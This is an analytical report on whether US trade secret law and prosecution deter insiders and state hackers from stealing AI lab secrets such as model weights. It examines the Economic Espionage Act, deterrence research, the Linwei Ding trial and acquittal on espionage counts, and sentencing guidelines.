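# Prosecution and trade secret law as deterrents against AI lab insiders and state operators

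## What would the law have to do to deter theft from an AI lab?

Competitors and foreign governments would like to have the information that advanced AI companies hold, and US law makes stealing it a crime. The Economic Espionage Act (EEA) of 1996 lets federal prosecutors charge the thief, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the company sue in federal court. Because the files may be long gone by the time a judge hears the case, much of what these laws add to a lab's security depends on whether the prospect of arrest or a lawsuit stops people from trying. That prospect is much weaker for a military hacker working in his own country than for an engineer in San Francisco, because the FBI can arrest only the engineer. Prosecutors usually charge such hackers publicly without ever seeing them in court.

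### What a lab has to lose

An AI lab's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, described them as the "crown jewels" of a lab's work and cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. He needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

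A lab also owns know-how, such as training code, ways of preparing data, and techniques that make a model cheaper to train or better at reasoning. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of such techniques with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model he builds afterwards, if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The theft of weights is also easier to monitor, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes, whereas someone can pass on an important technique in a short conversation.

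The designs of chips and data centres are another kind of secret. Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, took secrets of this kind, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the Justice Department's announcement of the charges (EIN Presswire, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*), his files covered Google's own AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

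All of this can qualify as a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers technical information of every type, including designs, methods and program code, however it is stored. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, even facts that an employee has memorised may count, though the instruction treats personal skills separately. That distinction can be hard to draw when a researcher moves from one lab to another. Because the law requires reasonable measures, a lab with careless security risks losing its legal protection along with its secrets. A lab that publishes a model's weights can no longer claim them as a trade secret.

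### Who decides to steal

A self-motivated insider is an employee or contractor who takes secrets for his own gain, without instructions from a state. Ding is the closest recent example, although his case shows that the category's boundary can be unclear. While working at Google he founded an AI company in China, and he applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme. The jury convicted him of both theft and economic espionage (taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that in August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and let the theft convictions stand. On the facts that survived, the threat of punishment is most likely to deter someone in Ding's position, because he made the decision, stood to collect the profit and faced the prison term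 himself.

A recruited insider takes secrets at the request of a foreign state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several ways a state can acquire one, including bribery, extortion, seduction and steering a candidate through the lab's ordinary hiring process. The intelligence service decides whether to make the approach, and it usually risks no more than embarrassment and the loss of a source. Only the employee, who decides whether to agree, risks prison. A planted candidate has already made that decision before the lab meets him.

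A state operator is an intelligence officer, soldier or contract hacker who works for a foreign state, usually from its territory. RAND's benchmark for a standard operation by a leading state is about 100 specialists working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million and state resources that include legal cover. The most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. The decision to steal is made by the operator's agency, which no court can imprison, and the operator is safe from arrest as long as he avoids countries that would hand him over.

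Outsiders may not be able to tell whom an insider is working for. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of intercepting conversations with a recording device hidden in a conference room. According to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint contains no explanation of what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. If the allegation is true, he may have acted for himself, for a competitor or for a government, and the threat of prison would have affected his decision differently in each case.

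### What a prosecution can achieve

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by making people expect to be punished for it, and deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed. Prosecutors provide the first and a lab's own security mostly provides the second, though some measures do both. After OpenAI found the recorder, it put a camera in the room, and according to the complaint the camera filmed the engineer checking behind the television where the device had been. An unannounced camera mainly helps to catch someone, but one that everyone knew about might have deterred the engineer.

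A prosecution can be useful even if it deters nobody. It can remove an offender, which criminologists call incapacitation. This helps more against a self-motivated insider, who has no successor waiting, than against an intelligence agency, which can assign another officer. An arrest can disrupt an operation that is still under way. OpenAI said it had evidence that the engineer planned to put listening devices in other parts of the building; if so, the arrest stopped him. A case also puts evidence on the public record. Prosecutors in the Ding case described how he copied files to a personal cloud account, and how an intern used his identification card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. Security teams at other labs can now look for the same pattern.

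These effects need to be assessed separately, because an indictment may be worthwhile even if it deters no one. It would also be a mistake to treat a conviction as proof of deterrence, because it shows that one theft was not deterred and is little evidence of how many other people it discouraged.

### The expected-punishment model

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A would-be offender compares what he stands to gain with the punishment multiplied by its probability. For theft from a lab, that probability is itself a product:

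P = d × r × a × c

Here d is the chance that the lab detects the theft and identifies the thief, r the chance that it then refers the matter to the authorities, a the chance that they arrest him once they know, and c the chance that a court convicts him after arrest. If F is the penalty and G the expected gain, both in the same units, the threat deters the theft when

P × F > G

Because P is the product of four probabilities, it can be low even when each stage often succeeds. If each stage succeeded half the time, to take invented figures, the thief would face a one in sixteen chance of punishment. Doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles P, but if one is close to zero, P is too, whatever the others are. For a state operator who stays at home, a is nearly zero, so a longer sentence adds little deterrence. Denial instead lowers G, the value of the secret times the chance of getting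 away with a usable copy. Better security therefore helps even if no one ever goes to court.

In this simple form, probability and penalty are interchangeable. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. Since investigators are expensive and a harsher statute costs little to pass, the cheapest policy would be to punish rarely and very severely. Much of the later research on deterrence bears on whether real offenders treat probability and penalty as interchangeable.

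The model also puts the whole cost at the end of the chain, and for a professional that is plainly wrong. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in his review *Deterrence*, points out that every stage carries costs of its own. An engineer loses his job when the lab finds him out and much of his reputation when the FBI arrests him, whatever the jury decides later. With J for the lost job and A for the harm that arrest does by itself, the expected cost becomes

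(d × J) + (d × r × a × A) + (P × F)

The first term needs no prosecutor at all.

The model also assumes that the thief knows the odds, weighs them calmly, wants something that a penalty can outweigh, and bears the penalty himself. Each of these assumptions can fail. An overconfident thief who believes nobody will notice treats d as zero, so neither the real odds nor the sentence deters him. An ideological thief may value the act so highly that G exceeds any penalty a court could impose. Under coercion, refusing also brings harm. If an intelligence service threatens an employee's family and he counts that harm as C, the law deters him only if P × F > G + C, and C may be enormous. A state that employs the thief can also offset part of the penalty, for example by promising money to his relatives or a comfortable job on release. If that support is worth K to him, only F − K still deters him.

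For state operators, better estimates would not fix the inequality, because the agency receives the gain while a hacker carries the risk. The relevant question is how much an indictment harms the agency, and prison terms are a poor measure of that.

### Certainty against severity

Most research on deterrence goes against the cheap policy of rare, harsh punishment. Nagin picked out five studies of imprisonment that he found convincing, and their results are mixed. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people pay. California's "three strikes" law, which exposed people with two serious convictions to 25 years or more for a third, was associated with arrest rates about 20% lower among them than in a comparable group with one such conviction, though Nagin adds that the prison costs probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences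 for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no visible effect. Crime did not fall measurably when young people in Florida turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men's estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points at the age of majority, but there was no convincing sign that they behaved differently.

Nagin reads the evidence as showing that the first months of a possible sentence deter crime, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little or perhaps no deterrence.

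The evidence on the risk of being caught is stronger. Studies of sudden changes in police numbers consistently find that more police means less serious crime. In one experiment, roughly doubling patrols in a city's highest-crime spots cut calls to the police by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension is what deters crime, a narrower claim than the usual one about the certainty of punishment. Almost all the evidence concerns the chance of getting caught, and it doesn't show that a higher conviction rate or mandatory prison after arrest would have a similar effect. The research therefore supports raising d and a, but leaves the effect of raising c largely untested.

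Other reviews agree on the main point. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", but it summarises an earlier essay by Nagin, so it adds little independent support. Chalfin and McCrary's review of the economics literature, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found the evidence for deterrence mixed overall. It found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

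### From street crime to skilled professionals

Nagin's five imprisonment studies were mostly of teenagers, people with earlier convictions and people who owed fines. None covered employees who steal from their employers. Nagin thinks the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of punishment partly because arrest alone brings censure from family and friends and a loss of economic standing. An AI engineer has more standing to lose, with a large salary, a career that depends on other people's trust and probably no arrest record, so he should fear exposure more. The deterrent effect of longer sentences probably flattens out for engineers too, though nobody has tested this. If it does, the difference between the maximum sentences of ten years a count for theft of trade secrets and fifteen for economic espionage should matter very little to someone deciding whether to copy a file.

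The finding about legal jobs is harder to apply to AI labs. An engineer at a leading lab already has an excellent job, so poverty is unlikely to be the motive. He may steal files because they would help him get a better position elsewhere. One Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer before he founded his own.

The findings on policing transfer least well to AI labs. Nagin believes that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being visibly present before it happens, and much less by investigating it afterwards. Nagin also recounts that after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply while fraud changed much less. Trade secret theft is more like fraud than robbery here, because the public police were never watching for it. The nearest equivalent to a patrol is the lab's own monitoring, and the lab also decides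 whether to report what it finds to the FBI. The lab therefore largely controls two of the four factors in P.

This research offers almost no guidance on deterring state operators. It measures how people respond to the risk of going to jail themselves, and the agency that gives a state operator his orders does not face that risk.

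## What must prosecutors prove against an employee who takes AI secrets?

The last of the four probabilities in the expected-punishment model is the chance that a court convicts the thief after his arrest. For a lab employee, that chance depends on what the Economic Espionage Act requires prosecutors to prove. It is usually easy to show that he copied the files, because company networks log transfers. Prosecutors must also prove his intent when he copied them, and for the more serious of the Act's two crimes they must connect that intent to a foreign government.

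### Theft and economic espionage

The federal criminal code makes theft of trade secrets a crime in section 1832 and economic espionage a crime in section 1831. Both crimes require prosecutors to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly stole it, copied it without permission, or received or possessed it knowing it was stolen, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Copying counts even if the owner still has the original, and the statute lists downloading, uploading, photographing and sending among the ways of doing it.

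The two crimes differ mainly in who is supposed to benefit.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must intend it or know it will follow | No requirement |
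| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce | No requirement |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

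A court can raise these fines to as much as twice the gain or loss from the crime, and it must order the offender to compensate the victim.

Section 1839 defines a foreign instrumentality as a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of a foreign government. An ordinary private company in China is neither, so an engineer who steals trade secrets for one commits theft but not economic espionage, unless he also intends or knows that the theft will benefit the Chinese government.

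Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone benefited, because both crimes depend on what the defendant intended or knew. But theft under section 1832 requires that he intended an economic benefit. An employee who leaked a model's weights on principle, hoping that nobody would make money from them, might fall outside that section. Prosecutors could argue that section 1831 applies because he knew foreign governments would download the weights, or they could look for a different statute. The interception charge against the OpenAI engineer, for example, doesn't depend on whether he recorded any trade secrets or on who stood to gain.

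Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crimes. Two federal appeals courts have held that a person can be guilty of attempt even if the information was not a trade secret, as long as he believed it was, though a third has expressed doubts. Under those rulings, the FBI can run a sting with worthless files. An employee may also be guilty of attempt even if the lab's software blocked his upload.

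Courts disagree about how much the defendant must know about the secret. The Justice Department argues that he need only know that the information was proprietary, meaning that it belonged to someone else with an exclusive right to it. The appeals court in *United States v. You* (2023) took much the same view. The California trial judge in *United States v. Chung* (2009), which involved a Boeing engineer, required proof that the defendant knew he had a trade secret. The difference should rarely matter at an AI lab, where employees sign confidentiality agreements and the most valuable files are obviously confidential.

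Under section 1837, prosecutors can charge either crime for conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or a US organisation, or if someone acted inside the United States to further the crime. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, had been a permanent resident since 2021, according to Mint, so the Act also applied to what he did in China. It probably also applies to a foreign hacker who copies files from a data centre in California.

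### Secrets that nobody sells

Prosecutors must prove that the secret is linked to commerce, a requirement that was once harder to meet. A jury convicted Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who copied source code from Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system before leaving for another firm. At the time, section 1832 covered a secret "related to or included in a product that is produced for or placed in" commerce. Goldman used the system for its own trading and had no plans to sell it. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction, holding that the wording covered only secrets related to products that the owner sold or meant to sell. Congress amended the section in December 2012, so the secret now need only relate to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce.

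The old wording would have been a serious problem for AI labs. A lab that offers its model over the internet sells the model's answers but keeps the weights, and normally the training code, to itself, much as Goldman kept its trading code. The amended wording covers both because they relate to a service that customers use. An experimental model that the lab never meant to release is a slightly harder case, because prosecutors would have to tie it to some product or service, which the economic espionage offense has never required.

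### Weights, training code and know-how

Model weights are very probably trade secrets, though Ding's case did not test this because his files described chips and data-centre software. The legal definition does not require a human author, so weights can qualify even though an automated training run produces them. Their economic value comes largely from rivals not having them. A rival could lawfully study a model's answers and might build an imitation, but the imitation would have different weights.

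A defence lawyer would more likely argue that the lab had not taken reasonable measures to protect the weights. The Congressional Research Service lists measures that courts have accepted, such as locked rooms, confidentiality agreements and limiting access to people who need it. The measures need not be extreme. In a case about Goodyear's tyre-making machines, an appeals court held that a company need not hide equipment from the employees who work with it. A lab can therefore let its researchers use the weights, but the defence would have a much better argument if the lab let every employee download a full copy without keeping a record.

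Training code can qualify too, but much of it may consist of published methods and open-source components. Before 2016, information qualified only if the public didn't generally know it and couldn't readily find it out. Congress then replaced "the public" in this test with people who could profit from the information. A training technique that researchers at rival labs generally know therefore doesn't qualify, even if nobody outside the field has heard of it.

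A secret combination of known parts can still qualify as a trade secret. A jury convicted Walter Liew in 2014 over DuPont's method for making a white pigment. On appeal, he argued that a combination is not a trade secret if a skilled person could reproduce it without undue difficulty, a point JD Supra notes he had not raised at trial. The Ninth Circuit rejected his arguments for a narrow definition, according to the law firm Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*.

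The Act gives labs much less help in protecting unwritten know-how than files, even though memorised secrets can count as trade secrets. A researcher who explains a training method to his new employer over lunch may well have stolen a trade secret, but prosecutors would struggle to prove it. Without evidence of copying, the defendant can argue that he had the same idea independently. In such cases, the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors suggests that the company may do better to sue first and return to prosecutors if more evidence turns up.

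### How Ding took Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the chips in its data centres, and his job gave him legitimate access to the designs. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists a series of uploads, containing many files, to his personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. To avoid immediate detection, he copied the documents' contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those.

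About three weeks after Ding started, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, began emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. A start-up incubator agreed to invest for a 7% stake, and in November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Zhisuan wrote in a document that month that it had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

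Google did not notice his uploads until he sent more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted any non-public Google information he had, without mentioning the more than 1,000 files in his first account. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. He also downloaded the stolen files from the first account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. He resigned on December 26, so he made these copies after signing the statement.

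Google learned of Ding's pitch in Beijing on or about December 29. It cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed the intern scanning Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before his flight. It arrested him on March 6, 2024, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

### From four counts to fourteen

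The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) contained four counts of theft under section 1832 and no espionage charge. Eleven months later, prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, charging both crimes for each of seven categories of secret.

Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria refused in June 2025. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* reports that he held that a thief can violate section 1831 by intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, even without sponsorship or disclosure. A Zhisuan memo about offering the company's services to public universities and city governments was enough for the case to go ahead.

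He was already uneasy, though, and called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than himself. He warned that prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the government, not just to China as a country. Law360 reported that at a hearing that April, he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

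At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors said that Ding had taken 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in total, but they asked the jury to treat only 105 of them as trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they matched the dates of his uploads with his work on the start-up, showing that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. Prosecution experts testified that the files would let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years.

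The defence attacked both the secrecy of the documents and Ding's intent. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the files, some files had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made some of the information public. His lawyer also argued that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that jurors convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation. So neither broad access inside Google nor the absence of a sale defeated the trade secret claim.

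### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

After the verdict, Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. A judge may acquit a defendant after a jury convicts only if no rational jury could have found every element proved beyond a reasonable doubt. On June 29, 2026, Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. He postponed his decision on the espionage counts.

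The problem with those counts was timing. The uploads that prosecutors had presented as the theft ended in spring 2023, and prosecutors had to prove that Ding had the Chinese government in mind when he made them. The evidence linking him to the state came from September to December 2023, when he sought work with state-controlled bodies, circulated slides that cited national AI policy and applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that at a hearing in May 2026 Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent the previous spring from his dealings in November.

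Prosecutors argued that the later dealings revealed a plan he had held all along, and that a reasonable jury could date it to May 2022. This argument is respectable, because people seldom write down their motives for a crime and juries often have to infer them from what happened next. The jurors had also heard 11 days of evidence, and they may have thought it obvious that someone building AI supercomputers in China would expect to work with the government. But the match between his uploads and his meetings with investors showed only that he was stealing to build a company, not that he already expected the state to benefit.

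The other answer relied on the files Ding downloaded to his own computer in December 2023. He was seeking the state's support by then, so if the download was a theft, he had the intention when he committed it. Chhabria replied that Ding could not steal the same information again by moving it to another device. At a second hearing, in June, he added that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a theft. In Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Ding's lawyer says prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

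Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts on August 20. He wrote that the evidence was insufficient for a rational jury to conclude that Ding had known or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that the Chinese government would benefit. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) reports his finding that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give anyone in it the secrets. The evidence merely suggested that, by late 2023, "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without sufficient evidence of an element of the crime.

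The dates favor the judge's position. When Ding began uploading, he had not founded Zhisuan, and the company recruiting him was a private start-up. The earliest evidence of his interest in state customers came more than a year later. A jury could reasonably suspect that he had always hoped to sell to the government, but that suspicion is not proof beyond reasonable doubt.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he knew or intended, at the time of the theft, that the Chinese government would benefit. They did not have to prove that he was working for China, because Chhabria had held in 2025 that a thief can commit economic espionage without any request from a government. The ruling is therefore narrower than some of the coverage suggested. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributed the acquittal to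 prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding was working for China.

### The appeal

In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing his conviction, MLex reported in October 2026 in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. He may argue that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, a claim that Chhabria rejected, as Law360 reported in June.

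Prosecutors may appeal too, and an appeals court that disagreed with Chhabria could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. When The Next Web covered the acquittal in August, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal. Chhabria's reasoning binds no other judge unless an appeals court takes up the question.

### The thief who looks for a backer later

An opportunist often copies files while he is deciding what to do next, and looks for investors or a new employer afterwards. Section 1832 suits this pattern because he commits the crime as soon as he copies a secret without permission, provided that he intends someone other than the owner to profit and knows that the owner will be harmed. He doesn't need a buyer, and the person he intends to profit can be himself. An employee who hoards files with no plan at all is harder to prosecute. Ding didn't fit that description,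 since prosecutors said he had begun looking for jobs in China in May 2022, the month of his first upload.

Economic espionage is hard to prove against an opportunist, because there may be no evidence of a state connection until long after he has copied the files. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof. Chhabria described Ding's conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). By contrast, a recruited insider's dealings with the foreign government begin before the theft, so if investigators can find his messages, they have evidence of a state connection from before he copied the files.

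An opportunist who takes secrets and later finds a state buyer can still fall under section 1831. The section covers sending or delivering a secret without permission, so handing the files to a government agency would be a new act, committed when he plainly knew who would benefit. Prosecutors might also charge him with possessing stolen secrets after he began to court the state. The judge in *Chung* listed possession, together with an intent to benefit a foreign government, among the elements of economic espionage. Chhabria might not have accepted that theory, given his view that Ding had completed his crime by spring 2023. Juries still convict people of economic espionage. The Department of Justice (2025) announced the conviction of a fibre-laser expert in New York two months before Ding's trial began.

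This leaves prosecutors weakest when they arrest a thief who has started looking for state money but has not yet handed anything over. For the lab, that is still a good time for an arrest, because the secret may not have reached anyone else. Prosecutors lose the heavier charge but can still bring a theft charge, which requires no proof about a foreign government.

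## How likely is an insider to be punished, and how severely?

Federal prosecutors rarely charge anyone under the Economic Espionage Act. By one count, they brought about 206 prosecutions from 1996 to 2019, roughly nine a year for the whole US economy. About 18 of those were for economic espionage under section 1831, fewer than one a year. The Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, counted 190 cases and 276 defendants up to 2020.

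*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an earlier study in the *Cardozo Law Review*, helps explain why such totals disagree. It used a search of PACER, the federal courts' online records system, which found 136 cases against 187 people charged under the Act between October 1996 and July 2015. A law firm's database contained another 43 cases. The search missed ten of these because they came from two court districts whose websites don't allow searches by statute, and it missed the other 33 probably because court clerks had miscoded them. Together the two sources give 179 cases in just under 19 years, or nine to ten a year on average, though the number varied a good deal from year to year.

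Even a complete list would miss some insiders, because prosecutors can use other laws. They accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of passing secret designs to China but charged him with wire fraud. The OpenAI engineer's interception charge is another example. The totals for economic espionage are also small enough for one ruling to matter. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), the Justice Department presented the verdict against Linwei Ding as the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Seven months later, the judge threw out the economic espionage part of the verdict.

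Nobody knows whether the number of thefts each year is closer to 20 or 20,000, so nine or ten cases a year could be a large share of them or a negligible one. The Cardozo study cites estimates of annual losses ranging from $19 billion to $445 billion.

For the same reason, prosecution counts can't show whether the Act has reduced theft. Cases might rise because more people are stealing or because the FBI is looking harder, and the Cardozo study leaves both explanations open for the increase in Chinese defendants after 2009. Measuring the Act's effect would require a count of thefts that didn't depend on enforcement, and some comparison with what would have happened without the law. The Cardozo study, which is about how prosecutors treat defendants of different backgrounds, has neither.

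### Who is charged, and what happens to them

In 48% of the cases in the Cardozo sample, the alleged beneficiary was an American company or person, often a competitor the employee was joining or a business he was starting. In 34%, the alleged beneficiary was in China. The remaining cases involved countries including India, Japan, South Korea and Israel, and none involved Russia.

Prosecutors convict most of the people they charge. In the sample, 72% of defendants pleaded guilty to charges under the Act or other serious charges, and another 11% lost at trial. Prosecutors dropped all charges against 19 people, four were acquitted, and two pleaded guilty only to making false statements. Four more were fugitives. The chance of conviction after arrest, the last factor in the expected-punishment model, is therefore probably around four in five. Most of the uncertainty is in the earlier stages,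 which leave no court records when they fail.

Prison terms are usually far below the ten-year maximum for theft. Convicted defendants with Western names received 11 months on average, and about half got only probation. Those with Chinese names received 25 months on average, and about a fifth got only probation. Lifhits's *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition* (2024) cites a remark from a 2018 sentencing in New York that the "vast, vast majority" of people sentenced under the statute get between zero and 24 months. She considers such sentences too low for thefts that help China, and blames much of this on how the sentencing guidelines measure harm.

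### How an estimate of loss becomes a prison term

A federal judge has to calculate a recommended range under the sentencing guidelines before choosing a sentence, but doesn't have to stay within it. The calculation gives the crime an offence level, which starts at 6 for theft of trade secrets. The judge adds levels for the financial loss and other aggravating facts, subtracts some if the defendant pleaded guilty, and looks up the result in a table that also accounts for past convictions.

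The size of the loss can add up to 30 offense levels, far more than anything else in a typical trade secret case. The table below uses the US Sentencing Commission's 2015 loss thresholds and assumes a defendant with no criminal record and no other adjustments.

| Loss | Levels added | Offence level | Recommended months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,500 or less | 0 | 6 | 0–6 |
| More than $150,000 | 10 | 16 | 21–27 |
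| More than $1.5 million | 16 | 22 | 41–51 |
| More than $9.5 million | 20 | 26 | 63–78 |
| More than $65 million | 24 | 30 | 97–121 |
| More than $550 million | 30 | 36 | 188–235 |

A judge adds two offense levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the country. If he knew or intended that it would benefit a foreign government, the judge adds four levels, with a minimum of level 14. For a first offender, level 14 carries a recommended sentence of 15 to 21 months, even if the theft caused no financial loss. Whether the crime is theft or economic espionage can therefore affect the recommended sentence as well as the maximum, though a large loss would raise the recommended sentence more.

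The guidelines define loss as the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the financial harm from the crime that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. It is often close to zero when someone copied a secret but never used it, because the owner still has the information and has lost no customers to a rival product. Prosecutors then have to rely on intended loss, the harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict", which can include harm that was never likely to happen. But since 2015, as Lifhits explains, intended loss has depended on what the defendant himself had in mind, and a thief who is thinking about his own start-up may never have estimated how much his employer would lose.

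A theft conviction does not establish that the thief intended a loss. A jury can convict someone who knew the owner would be harmed, but the sentencing guideline counts only harm that the thief was trying to cause. A judge can therefore accept that an engineer knew he was injuring his employer and still find an intended loss of zero.

Lifhits examines three of the ways courts value a secret: what it cost to develop, the profits the owner stood to lose, and what the thief gained. For model weights, the choice of method could determine almost the whole prison sentence. Suppose an employee copies a model that cost $78 million to train, RAND's figure for GPT-4, and the FBI arrests him before he uses it. If the judge accepts the training cost as the loss, the recommended range is about eight to ten years. If the judge requires proof of the harm the employee wanted to cause, and prosecutors have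 none, the range is zero to six months. Training cost is a poor measure of the lab's loss, since the lab still has the model, but it reflects what the thief would have saved. It is also much easier to prove than a forecast of lost sales.

Plea bargains often settle the loss amount. In a California case about possessing an employer's proprietary information, a mathematician pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed with prosecutors on a loss of $206,582.29, enough to add ten offense levels. Such a precise figure is not necessarily an accurate valuation of the secret. Lifhits found that some judges have sentenced below the recommended range because they distrusted the loss estimate behind it.

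### Ding's sentence

Prosecutors asked Judge Vince Chhabria to sentence Ding to nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). They argued that the sentence should deter other insiders who might see stealing American technology as a shortcut to personal gain (World Journal, *竊AI機密 前谷歌華人工程師丁林偉求刑5年 間諜罪因證據不足推翻*). His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement.

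The two sides were so far apart mainly because they disagreed about loss. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises the defence's argument that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding had intended to cause any. The defence could quote the judge's view that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground. His lack of business success helped him against the espionage charges and again at sentencing.

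Chhabria put the guideline range at zero to six months. For a first offender, that means an offence level of 8 or below, so he added at most two levels, on balance, to the starting level of 6. A recommendation of nearly six years would require a level of about 25 to 27. The acquittal also mattered, because convictions for economic espionage would have set a minimum level of 14.

On September 1, 2026, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day, almost twice the top of the sentencing range. He considered the range too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint. He also refused home confinement, partly because it would not deter others, NDTV Profit reported. He therefore gave weight to deterrence but thought about a year was enough. Research on the severity of punishment gives that view some support. But an engineer weighing a theft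 worth millions might not regard one year as a serious risk.

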